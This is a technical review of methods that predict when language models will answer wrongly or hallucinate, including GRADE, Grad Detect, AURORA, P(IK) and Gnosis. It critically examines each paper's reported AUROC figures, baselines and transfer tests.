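The squared gradient norm was little better than chance at predicting which TriviaQA questions a language model would get wrong. It reduces the whole gradient to its length, and its derivation does not use examples of right and wrong answers. Several detectors from 2026 instead keep some of the gradient's structure, usually as a few numbers per layer, and use a classifier trained on questions for which the researchers already know whether the model succeeds. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes an earlier detector that used a classifier trained on embeddings and a measure of how sensitive the output is to the input.

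Training a classifier on the gradient makes the results harder to interpret. A classifier can find useful patterns in almost any detailed description of a question, so a high score is evidence that the gradient helps only if the same classifier would do worse without the gradient.

### Why GRADE does not read hidden states directly

Wang and colleagues designed GRADE because they distrusted hidden states as evidence of what a model knows. In their motivating experiment, a model answered questions with and without a retrieved document in the prompt. They plotted its last-layer hidden states with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The points separated clearly by whether the prompt contained a document, but not by whether the answer was right. They concluded that hidden states mix the knowledge a question requires with irrelevant properties such as length and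 style.

The plot shows only a risk that a probe trained on one kind of prompt will rely on something that changes when the prompt does. It doesn't support a stronger conclusion because a two-dimensional plot shows the largest differences between points, whereas a probe can use a direction that accounts for very little of the variation.

### Two losses and the span of the hidden states

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. GRADE uses the feed-forward block's final weight matrix, W. For token s, the block computes an intermediate hidden state h_s and outputs Wh_s.

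The before-answer version of GRADE uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities as its loss, while the after-answer version uses the model's own answer as a stand-in label. For long chains of reasoning, Wang and colleagues split the answer at punctuation marks, compute a gradient for each step and average the results.

Write δ_s for the derivative of the loss with respect to the block's output at token s, which the backward pass supplies. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is

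g = Σ_s δ_s h_sᵀ

The last-layer formula, (p − t)hᵀ, has the same form with a single term. Every row of the gradient g is a weighted sum of the hidden states, so it lies in their span, the set of all such sums.

GRADE uses this fact to express the gradient in coordinates relative to the hidden states. Let H be the matrix with rows h_s and D the matrix with rows δ_s, so that g = DᵀH. If the hidden states are linearly independent, which is typical when each has thousands of entries and the text has fewer tokens, the coordinates are

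A = gHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹ = Dᵀ

The method then measures the rank of C_g = AᵀA. The paper writes this matrix in a longer form, but substituting for A cancels the hidden states and leaves C_g = DDᵀ. Each entry of C_g is the product of two tokens' backward signals.

The whole gradient always lies in the span of the hidden states, so projecting it onto that span removes nothing. The final score compares how varied the backward signals are with how varied the hidden states are. Wang and colleagues describe this score as the proportion of the activated knowledge that would need updating, but it isn't obvious that it measures that.

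### Stable rank and the ratio in each layer

The rank of C_g is the number of independent directions it contains, which equals its number of nonzero singular values. In practice nearly all singular values are slightly above zero, so the rank depends on an arbitrary cutoff below which they are counted as zero. In one of the paper's examples, lowering the cutoff from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raises the rank from 269 to 299.

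The stable rank avoids the cutoff by dividing the sum of the singular values by the largest one:

stable rank = Σ_i λ_i / λ_1

If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the ordinary rank is 3, but the stable rank is 10/8 = 1.25 because one direction dominates. If they are 4, 4 and 2, the stable rank is 2.5. Adding a fourth value of 0.0001 would raise the ordinary rank to 4 and leave the stable rank almost unchanged. The after-answer version squares the singular values first, which reduces the influence of small ones further and gives 1.03 and 2.25 in the two examples. (As printed, the paper's formula for this version always equals the number of singular values, presumably because of a mistyped subscript.)

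Doubling the gradient multiplies every λ by four but doesn't change the stable rank. GRADE therefore discards the gradient's size, which GradNorm and the squared norm depend on, and keeps information about its directions.

The last step divides the gradient's stable rank by the hidden states' stable rank. If the hidden states have a stable rank of 5, the two examples give ratios of 0.25 and 0.5. This is meant to correct for input length, since longer inputs raise both ranks. On HotpotQA questions that the model couldn't answer even with a retrieved document, the correlation with length was 0.59 for the hidden states' rank, 0.36 for the gradient's stable rank and 0.18 for the ratio.

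The probe is a small five-layer network that takes one ratio from each of the model's layers, 32 in total for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues also tried a threshold on the middle layer's ratio, the last layer's ratio or the average ratio, and all three did clearly worse than the probe. The average ratios for answerable and unanswerable questions are close at every layer, so a larger ratio does not reliably mean a larger knowledge gap.

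In the before-answer version, the last layer's ratio contains no information from the gradient. Only the final token's output in that layer can affect the next-token prediction, so only one δ_s is nonzero and the gradient's stable rank is exactly 1. The feature is therefore 1 divided by the stable rank of the hidden states. Ratios from earlier layers do include information from the backward pass, because attention connects the tokens. An obvious control would be to train the same probe on the hidden states' stable ranks alone. The paper's ablation instead uses the gradient's stable rank alone, which does well but usually worse than the ratio.

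### Results on six datasets

Three of the datasets contain factual questions: Natural Questions (taken from Google searches), TriviaQA, and HotpotQA (which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles). MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition mathematics. A question counts as answerable if the model gets it right in at least 80% of sampled attempts, and as unanswerable if it gets it right in at most 20% (60% and 40% for GSM8K). Wang and colleagues drop the questions in between, which make up 8% to 23% of each dataset. This makes the task easier than in real use, where nobody can remove the borderline questions in advance.

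Align-P, the main competitor, is a probe trained on hidden states from before the answer. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Align-P | 0.793 | 0.855 | 0.806 | 0.506 | 0.766 | 0.607 |
| | GRADE, before answer | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.841 |
| | GRADE, after answer | 0.841 | 0.774 | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.893 | 0.962 |
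| Qwen2.5 7B | Align-P | 0.704 | 0.833 | 0.745 | 0.476 | 0.669 | 0.797 |
| | GRADE, before answer | 0.814 | 0.862 | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.828 | 0.879 |
| | GRADE, after answer | 0.802 | 0.776 | 0.866 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Align-P | 0.730 | 0.799 | 0.855 | 0.534 | 0.776 | 0.636 |
| | GRADE, before answer | 0.907 | 0.932 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
| | GRADE, after answer | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.838 | 0.821 | 0.934 |

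The before-answer version performs best on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the after-answer version performs best on nearly all the multi-step tasks. On TriviaQA, including the answer makes detection worse for all three models. This may be partly because the labels record how often the model answers a question correctly over several attempts, rather than whether the particular answer used to compute the gradient is right.

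The claim that GRADE consistently outperforms every baseline isn't true of accuracy. On MMLU, Align-P has the highest accuracy for all three models (0.759, 0.755 and 0.782, compared with 0.727, 0.735 and 0.768 for the better version of GRADE), even though its AUROC is close to 0.5. This is probably because about three quarters of the MMLU questions fall into one class and Align-P nearly always predicts that class. If so, GRADE ranks the questions much better, but its yes-or-no decisions are no more accurate than always predicting that class. The paper also reports that the before-answer version has the best result in 19 of 36 comparisons, but its table shows 14 for that version and 19 for the after-answer version.

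The most interesting test uses 500 questions to which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Measures of uncertainty should miss these errors because the model is confident, like the classifier that calls the Shiba Inu a fox. GRADE flagged 72.6% and Align-P 67.5%, while an entropy score flagged 32.8% and a check for agreement between repeated answers flagged none. Training on outcomes makes this possible, because a probe can learn from correctly labeled answers which confident ones tend to be wrong. But the test also needs a matching set of questions that the model confidently gets right, since a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on this one.

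Wang and colleagues also use row sums of C_g to score individual tokens. In a correct GSM8K solution, the high scores fall on a few words such as "multiply", while in an incorrect one they spread from a unit conversion through the tokens that follow. Two examples are too few to show whether the scores locate mistakes reliably.

### Paraphrases, length and added documents

The argument against hidden states was that they change with irrelevant features of the input, so Wang and colleagues tested whether GRADE is more stable. They had another model rephrase each question, kept only the pairs of original and rephrased questions for which the answer's correctness stayed the same, and measured the relative change in each detector's performance. On MATH, Align-P's AUROC changed by 42.0%, while GRADE's changed by 6.3% before answering and 3.5% after. On MMLU, Align-P's changed by 27.6%, compared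 with less than 2% for GRADE.

Other methods were sometimes steadier than GRADE. The AUROC of Internal Confidence, an untrained score that combines the probability of the word "Yes" at several layers, changed by 2.1% on TriviaQA and 0.4% on HotpotQA, less than either version of GRADE. On Natural Questions, the accuracy of GRADE's after-answer version changed by 9.6%, compared with 7.5% for Align-P. A weak detector can also be steady, so these figures mean little without the scores in the previous table.

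The transfer tests give better evidence that the ratio depends less on the form of the prompt than Align-P's hidden states do. GRADE was more accurate than Align-P on all three factual datasets when the researchers trained on long inputs and tested on short ones, or the reverse. It was also more accurate on all three when they trained on prompts with a retrieved document and tested on prompts without one, or the reverse. Its AUROC was higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were on TriviaQA. The largest gap was on HotpotQA, where GRADE had an AUROC of 0.842 and Align-P had 0.673 when trained without documents and tested with them.

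### Grad Detect: comparing a question with average gradients

GRADE takes its loss from the model's own predictions, while *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses two fixed replies as labels, such as "Sure" and "Unfortunately". It appends a reply to the question, computes the loss on the reply alone and takes the gradient with respect to the same feed-forward matrix W in each layer. This gradient does not use the model's actual answer, so Grad Detect predicts whether the model will succeed from the question, as GRADE does in its before-answer version.

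The researchers first sort a set of questions by whether the model, responding normally, answers correctly, answers incorrectly or doesn't answer. For each category, layer and reply, they average the gradients to get a reference gradient. A new question's features are the cosine similarities between its gradients and these references. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a layer's gradient were (3, 4), its similarity would be 0.6 to a "correct" reference of (1, 0) and 0.8 to an "incorrect" reference of (0, 1). Real gradients have millions of entries, but each comparison gives one number. A small transformer then classifies the question from these numbers, treating the layers as a sequence.

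Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions), PopQA (questions about obscure people and things) and TruthfulQA. They used another language model to grade the answers and checked 500 of the grades by hand. They balanced the classes, so random guessing gets 50% on the two-way tasks.

| Task | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect, declined questions excluded | 71.3–77.8% | 0.78–0.86 |
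| Answered or declined | 94.4–99.5% | 0.97–0.99 |

### How far the Grad Detect figures can be trusted

The paper describes splitting the balanced data in half, one half for the reference gradients and the other for training the classifier. It doesn't describe a third set for testing. The researchers may have held some questions out of the training half, and they mention a development set for choosing settings, but the reported accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing which questions produced them. The main results are also for the best reference category, and choosing that category by its score would bias them slightly upward.

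The results are also suspiciously regular. For all eleven models, accuracy is 0.3 or 0.4 points lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, and 0.2 or 0.3 points lower on PopQA. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so even if all of them were used for testing, chance alone would move each accuracy by about 1.5 points. Differences this constant are very unlikely if each figure was measured separately.

The comparison with other methods covers only correctness on TriviaQA. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the eleven models.

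| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model judges its own answer | 0.52–0.57 |
| Agreement among 5 answers | 0.61–0.68 |
| Probe on last-layer hidden states | 0.69–0.77 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 answers | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 |

Grad Detect is ahead for every model, and it is fast, taking 92 milliseconds per question on a 3-billion-weight model, compared with 450 for semantic entropy. But the paper's text exaggerates the lead over semantic entropy, giving it as 10 to 12 points of accuracy when the full table shows 3 to 6.

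The useful signal is highly redundant across layers rather than concentrated at the end, although the abstract also reports that the final five layers hold over 97% of it. The last five layers alone give 98 to 99% of the accuracy that all the layers give, and the first five alone give 96 to 97%. These percentages include the 50% accuracy that guessing would achieve. Measured above chance, the last five layers retain 95 to 99% of the performance and the first five retain 90 to 92%. This redundancy is less surprising for gradients than for hidden states, because a gradient in an early layer already depends on every later layer through the backward pass.

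The choice of reference also matters surprisingly little. Kamat and colleagues trained classifiers with twelve combinations of reference category and fixed replies, found that their accuracies were within 2 points of each other, and interpreted this as robustness. But if similarity to the average "declined" gradient separates right from wrong answers about as well as similarity to the average "correct" gradient, the references may be convenient directions to measure along rather than profiles of distinct kinds of behaviour.

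### Would a probe without gradients do as well?

Neither paper settles this, because neither compares gradients with the best available use of hidden states. For GRADE, the fair comparison is between Align-P and the before-answer version, since Align-P doesn't use the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient's advantage in AUROC is 0.001 on GSM8K and 0.004 on HotpotQA, but over 0.2 on MMLU and MATH, where Align-P does badly.

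Two other methods based on hidden states also performed close to chance on MMLU. The hidden states still contain information about success there, because the model computes its output probabilities from them, and a simple entropy score computed from those probabilities, with no training, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on the same model. The entropy score is therefore the better comparison for MMLU, and the after-answer version of GRADE, which reached 0.778, beats it by about 0.05.

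Grad Detect compares gradient features from every layer with a hidden-state probe that reads only the last layer. The text describes the probe as better than all the output-based methods, but in the tables it does worse than one of them, the highest softmax probability, on all eleven models. That probability is computed directly from the probe's own input, so the probe is a weak baseline.

A probe's performance depends heavily on where it reads the hidden states. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at several positions in the text and found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

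| Position of the probe | TriviaQA | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer token | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On mathematics, moving a probe from the end of the question to the answer raised its score by 0.23, about as much as before-answer GRADE's advantage over Align-P on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B. Probes at the exact answer scored in the same range as after-answer GRADE, which scored 0.774 on TriviaQA and 0.962 on MATH. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the mathematics questions and the models differ, and GRADE's test leaves out questions that the model gets right only some of the time. But they make it plausible that a well-placed probe would match GRADE once an answer exists. The case for gradients is stronger before an answer exists, because the gradient results there look better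 than the probe's 0.77.

The wording of the question could also explain part of the success, and neither paper controls for it. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted Llama 3 8B's errors on HotpotQA using a small separate model that saw only the question. It reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.81 for a hidden-state probe. On mathematics, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, got 0.58 to 0.72 from word frequencies and 0.64 to 0.85 from linear probes on hidden states. Much of a detector's advantage over guessing can therefore come from recognising hard kinds of question.

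A fair test would train a classifier on the hidden states from every layer and the output probabilities, then train the same type of classifier on the same labelled questions with the gradient features added. If the second classifier were more accurate on new questions, the gradient would be supplying information that the first couldn't extract from the forward pass. Most users also need to know what the gradient adds, since they already run the forward pass. GRADE's backward pass adds only 2 to 3% to the running time of each reasoning step but 13 to 21% to memory use.

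### Does predicting a refusal show knowledge of a gap?

Grad Detect is much better at predicting whether a model will decline to answer than at predicting whether an answer will be right. Kamat and colleagues call the first problem effectively solved, but they report no baselines for it. An obvious baseline is the probability that the reply will begin with words such as "Unfortunately" or "I'm sorry".

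That baseline could plausibly perform almost as well. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their next-token probabilities determine how each reply begins. The gradient depends on the same probabilities. With "Sure" as the stand-in label, the error signal at the output is p − t, where p is the vector of next-token probabilities and t is 1 for "Sure" and 0 for every other token. The signal therefore shows which words the model was likely to produce instead of "Sure", and detecting a refusal from it may only mean recognizing the refusal's opening words.

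Models can learn to decline certain kinds of question regardless of what they know, so even a perfect prediction of refusals wouldn't show that the model lacked the answers. The "did not answer" category also includes hedges that never commit to an answer and replies without content. An experimenter could connect refusing with a knowledge gap only by making the model answer the questions it declined and checking that it usually gets them wrong. The correctness task leaves those questions out, but it does show that the models answered many other questions incorrectly, so declining was at best a partial guide to their gaps.

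In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne (2025) found more direct evidence of a link between a model's internal state and its declining to answer, without using gradients. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly from its hidden states after it had read the question but before it produced any tokens. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", that reply correlated strongly with the probe's score, so the hidden states that precede a refusal resemble those that precede a wrong answer. This correlation doesn't show whether the model declines because of that internal state.

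### Transfer between datasets

If gradients reflect missing knowledge in general, a detector trained on one set of questions should work on another. Wang and colleagues trained GRADE on each dataset and tested it on the others. The after-answer version transferred best, followed by the before-answer version and then Align-P. The last two lost a lot of accuracy between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This is a bad sign because both datasets consist of short factual questions, so transfer between them should be among the easiest. Kamat and colleagues infer that their method generalizes because its accuracy is similar on four datasets, but they don't report training the classifier on one dataset and testing it on another.

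*AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), another detector built on loss gradients, provides the most detailed transfer results. It takes the gradient for a question and a supplied answer, calculates how one training step would change each weight matrix, and compares the matrix before and after. One feature measures whether the step would change the direction of some rows or columns much more than others. Another measures how far the step would rotate the matrix away from its main directions. Zhang and colleagues compared AURORA with HARP, a detector based on hidden states, on four models and four datasets. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and faithful answers.

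HARP was slightly ahead of AURORA for every model on the dataset used for training. On Llama 3 8B, for example, HARP averaged 0.953 and AURORA 0.942. AURORA had the higher average across all four test datasets in 14 of 16 combinations of model and training data, or 13 if the training dataset is left out of the average.

AURORA's advantage over HARP depends heavily on the training data. When both detectors trained on HaluEval, a collection of faithful and hallucinated answers, AURORA was about 12 points better on the other datasets. When they trained on any of the other three, it was only about 1 point better on average. HARP therefore seems to learn something peculiar to HaluEval that AURORA partly avoids. That is useful, but it doesn't show that AURORA has found a general signature of hallucination. HaluEval also supplies ready-made answers, so a detector trained on it learns to judge text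 the model didn't write rather than to find questions the model would get wrong. AURORA's classifier is also large, with 16 layers of width 4,096, or roughly 250 million weights. A fair comparison of gradients with hidden states would need classifiers of similar size.

Probes trained on hidden states can also transfer well. Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne found that probes trained on trivia worked on other knowledge datasets but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. Orgad and colleagues found transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. GRADE's difficulty transferring between its two trivia datasets suggests that gradients have similar limits.

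### Transfer between languages

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tests whether a detector trained in English works in Arabic, and the reverse. One of the detector's features, the "mean probability gradient", is the average absolute change in the highest token probability from one generated token to the next, not the gradient of a loss. If the top probabilities for three successive tokens are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the changes are 0.3 and 0.2, and the feature is 0.25. Computing it requires no label or backward pass. The remaining features come from hidden states, attention and token probabilities, so the study tests whether forward-pass signals transfer between the two languages.

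It is still a useful guide to the problems a gradient detector would face. Alansari and colleagues translated TruthfulQA into Arabic, kept the 772 questions that remained usable after translation, and added HalluScore, a set of Arabic questions. For six models, they trained a small classifier in one setting and tested it in another. The table shows AUROC, with EN and AR marking the English and Arabic versions of TruthfulQA.

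| Model | EN → EN | AR → AR | EN → AR | AR → EN | HalluScore → HalluScore | AR → HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Silma | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Ministral | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

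How well a detector transfers between English and Arabic depends on the model. Phi-4-mini's detector lost almost no performance in either direction, while Silma's did worse than guessing in both. The researchers suggest that models trained on many languages represent English and Arabic more similarly than models specialised in Arabic do. For these tests they also rescaled each language's features separately, so a detector would need a batch of unlabelled answers in the new language before it could judge any answer in that language.

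The HalluScore results are much less certain. The test set has 206 questions, and the models hallucinated on nearly all of them. Phi-4-mini's detector had the same F1 score, 97.77, in every run. A detector that flags every answer would get this score if 197 of the 206 answers were hallucinated. In that case, the AUROC depends on only nine correct answers, so its apparent improvement from 0.57 to 0.72 after training on the other dataset could easily be chance.

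Of the three groups of features, those from hidden states were the most informative in most settings, and those from token probabilities, which include the so-called gradient, were the least consistent. These results don't show whether a loss gradient transfers across languages better or worse than the hidden states it is computed from, so GRADE, Grad Detect and AURORA would each need their own test across languages.

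## Networks trained to predict their own errors

A gradient score doesn't require a record of a system's past mistakes, but it also can't learn from one. The alternative is to train a predictor on the system's past successes and failures. GRADE and Grad Detect do this with gradient features, while other predictors compute no gradients at test time. Both kinds of predictor require someone to first determine which of the system's outputs were wrong.

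### Robots that collect their own error labels

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, get these labels without human labellers in two ways. The first is to check a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two images, against a more accurate depth sensor on the same robot. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor. The second is to check the robot's earlier estimates of where an object was against its later ones, which can draw on views from more angles because the robot has moved.

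The predictor is a separate network that takes raw sensor data, such as a patch of a camera image, and outputs the likely error. It has no access to the internal workings of the system it monitors, which need not be a neural network. Although the method is called introspective perception, the predictor works from outside the system, having learned from logs which scenes tend to cause errors.

In one test, an error predictor monitored software that tracks a robot's position from camera images. The predictor learned to rate visual features on reflections, glare and the robot's own shadow as unreliable, though nobody had listed these as problems. When the software gave such features less weight, the average distance between tracking failures on a university campus rose from 357 to 621 metres. On KITTI, an easier driving dataset, the average position error didn't change.

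Rabiee and Biswas also tested the method in a simulated city on GA-Net, a deep network that estimates depth from stereo images. They counted a pixel as a failure if its estimated depth was wrong by more than a metre. They compared the method with an ensemble of three networks and with dropout sampling, which runs one network three times with random units switched off. Both alternatives measure uncertainty by how much the outputs differ, and both have a setting that can be tuned on training data. F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are failures with the share of failures that are flagged.

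| Method | F1, same city | F1, new neighbourhood | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective perception | 0.687 | 0.652 | 17 ms | 17 MB |
| Ensemble, tuned | 0.720 | 0.720 | 245 ms | 222 MB |
| Dropout sampling, tuned | 0.626 | 0.672 | 245 ms | 222 MB |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.616 | 0.488 | | |
| Dropout sampling, untuned | 0.494 | 0.488 | | |

These F1 scores seem to be averages over failures and non-failures, because untuned dropout sampling flagged almost nothing and still scored 0.494. A score near 0.49 therefore indicates little or no ability to detect failures. The predictor's main advantage is speed, since it runs about 15 times as fast as the ensemble. The ensemble identified failures better than the predictor, and in the new neighbourhood dropout sampling did too. In both places, though, the predictor assigned better probabilities than either method, as measured by log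 likelihood. Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that the predictor can go wrong on unfamiliar scenes, and propose that robots keep collecting training data wherever they work.

### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied two kinds of self-assessment in language models with up to 52 billion weights. One of them, P(True), requires no extra training. The model answers a question, then sees the question and its answer again and chooses between "True" and "False". The score is the probability it gives to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it much better calibrated, and showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped on short-answer tasks. P(True) beat the gradient estimates of Grünefeld and colleagues on TriviaQA but not on TruthfulQA.

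P(IK), short for "probability that I know", estimates whether the model itself can answer a question correctly, whereas P(True) judges a particular answer, which could have come from anyone. To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They added an output for the score to the model and fine-tuned the whole model. The model produces the score at the end of the question, before it generates any answer. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864.

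The labels measure how likely the model is to answer correctly, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, even if it could not tell which numbers are composite.

P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt, although its training used only questions without supporting text. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The increase is appropriate, but the article would make the question easier for any reader, so it doesn't show that P(IK) was based on the model's own memory.

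### How many graded answers are enough?

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained estimators for six models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Each estimator takes a question and a proposed answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. In the simplest version, a small network takes the model's last hidden state as input, and the model stays fixed. In the best version, the researchers ask the model whether the answer is correct and fine-tune a small set of added weights, which also changes the hidden states.

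The estimators were tested on MMLU with the answer choices removed. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the simpler baselines and worked almost as well as 20,000. The resulting estimates are useful but far from reliable, with an average AUROC of 0.716 and an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.8% across the six models. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, the ECE was 29.9%, while the AUROC was nearly the same. The fine-tuned estimator is a modified copy of the model, so the weights used to judge an answer differ from those used to produce it.

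### Gnosis: a predictor that reads the whole answer

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a predictor with about 5 million weights that is added to an unchanged language model. Gnosis uses the last-layer hidden states of all the tokens, whereas most probes use the hidden state of a single token. It also uses the attention maps from every layer, which record how much each token draws on the others. It compresses the hidden states to a fixed number of positions (192, for example) and each attention map to a fixed grid. Two small networks summarise these inputs, and a third uses the summaries to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Because the compressed inputs have a fixed size, Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds even for very long answers.

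Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate predictor for each language model, using answers to about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and 40,000 TriviaQA questions. They labelled the answers automatically by comparing them with the known solutions. The training data did not include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B. The reward model is a separate language model trained to score answers.

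| Method | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion weights | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The results are strong, but the claim that Gnosis "consistently outperforms" large external judges is exaggerated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the answers from their text, had a higher AUROC than Gnosis in three of the 12 combinations of model and subject. For mathematics answers from gpt-oss-20B, the largest model tested, Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. Training and testing both excluded responses with no valid final answer, so the results don't cover that kind of failure.

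The comparison doesn't establish that the internal signals explain Gnosis's advantage because Gnosis, unlike the external judges, was trained on tens of thousands of graded answers from the model it would judge, mostly on similar questions. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the text of those same answers. Although Gnosis was trained on complete answers, it came close to its full accuracy when given only 40% of an answer, so a system could use it to abandon a failing attempt early.

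### Training the model to express its own doubts

Gnosis's estimate stays outside the language model. Two methods from 2026 instead train the model that answers to produce the estimate itself.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, start from STaR, a method in which a model generates solutions to problems and then trains on the correct ones. They argue that STaR makes models overconfident because the models never learn from their failures. EpiCaR also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct, using every solution it generated, right or wrong. The model still learns how to solve problems only from the correct solutions. The researchers repeat this cycle of generation and training three times. They measure confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

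The table gives results on MATH for five of the six models, in the order original model / STaR / EpiCaR.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6 / 7.4 / 8.6 | 0.555 / 0.562 / 0.568 | 0.376 / 0.382 / 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3 / 13.5 / 14.4 | 0.544 / 0.570 / 0.595 | 0.496 / 0.494 / 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.4 / 38.2 / 42.3 | 0.408 / 0.430 / 0.637 | 0.101 / 0.124 / 0.297 |
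| Qwen3 4B | 40.7 / 43.2 / 43.5 | 0.676 / 0.765 / 0.835 | 0.093 / 0.273 / 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 / 49.5 / 49.8 | 0.727 / 0.710 / 0.797 | 0.196 / 0.179 / 0.131 |

EpiCaR gave all six models a higher AUROC than they had originally or after STaR, but it improved the calibration of only three. The evidence that STaR damages self-assessment is also weaker than Yeom and colleagues suggest, because STaR raised AUROC in four of the six models.

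The large fall in ECE for Llama 3 3B means little. The model gets 8.6% of problems right, and assigning 8.6% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.078, better than EpiCaR's 0.097. The gains for Qwen3 8B are more meaningful, since its Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.25 for a constant confidence. In the 8-billion-parameter models, a vote over 10 solutions weighted by EpiCaR's confidence matched or beat a majority vote over 30 solutions from STaR.

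Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a higher reward. In one version, the model answers a factual question and then states a confidence p. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

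q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The maximum is q², so better answers also score higher. After training, accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, well below the 0.23 that a constant confidence would give.

The other version trains the model to write a marker during its reasoning when it is uncertain. A correct answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38% to 59% across six datasets. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of this gain could come from learning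 the format, because the share of responses that included the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

Both signals can trigger a search for evidence. On five sets of questions, the original model got 25.9% exactly right without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. The model trained to state its confidence got 41.6% while searching on 48% of questions, and the model trained to use the marker got 40.9% while searching on 61%. Guo and colleagues plausibly attribute the gains over other search methods to better decisions about when to search, but training may also have made the models better at using the evidence or formatting their answers. Having the trained models search on randomly chosen questions would separate these explanations.

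### What happens when the task changes

To test transfer, Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of P(IK) on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. Neither training set included GSM8K's word problems. The table gives AUROC for the largest model.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
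|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
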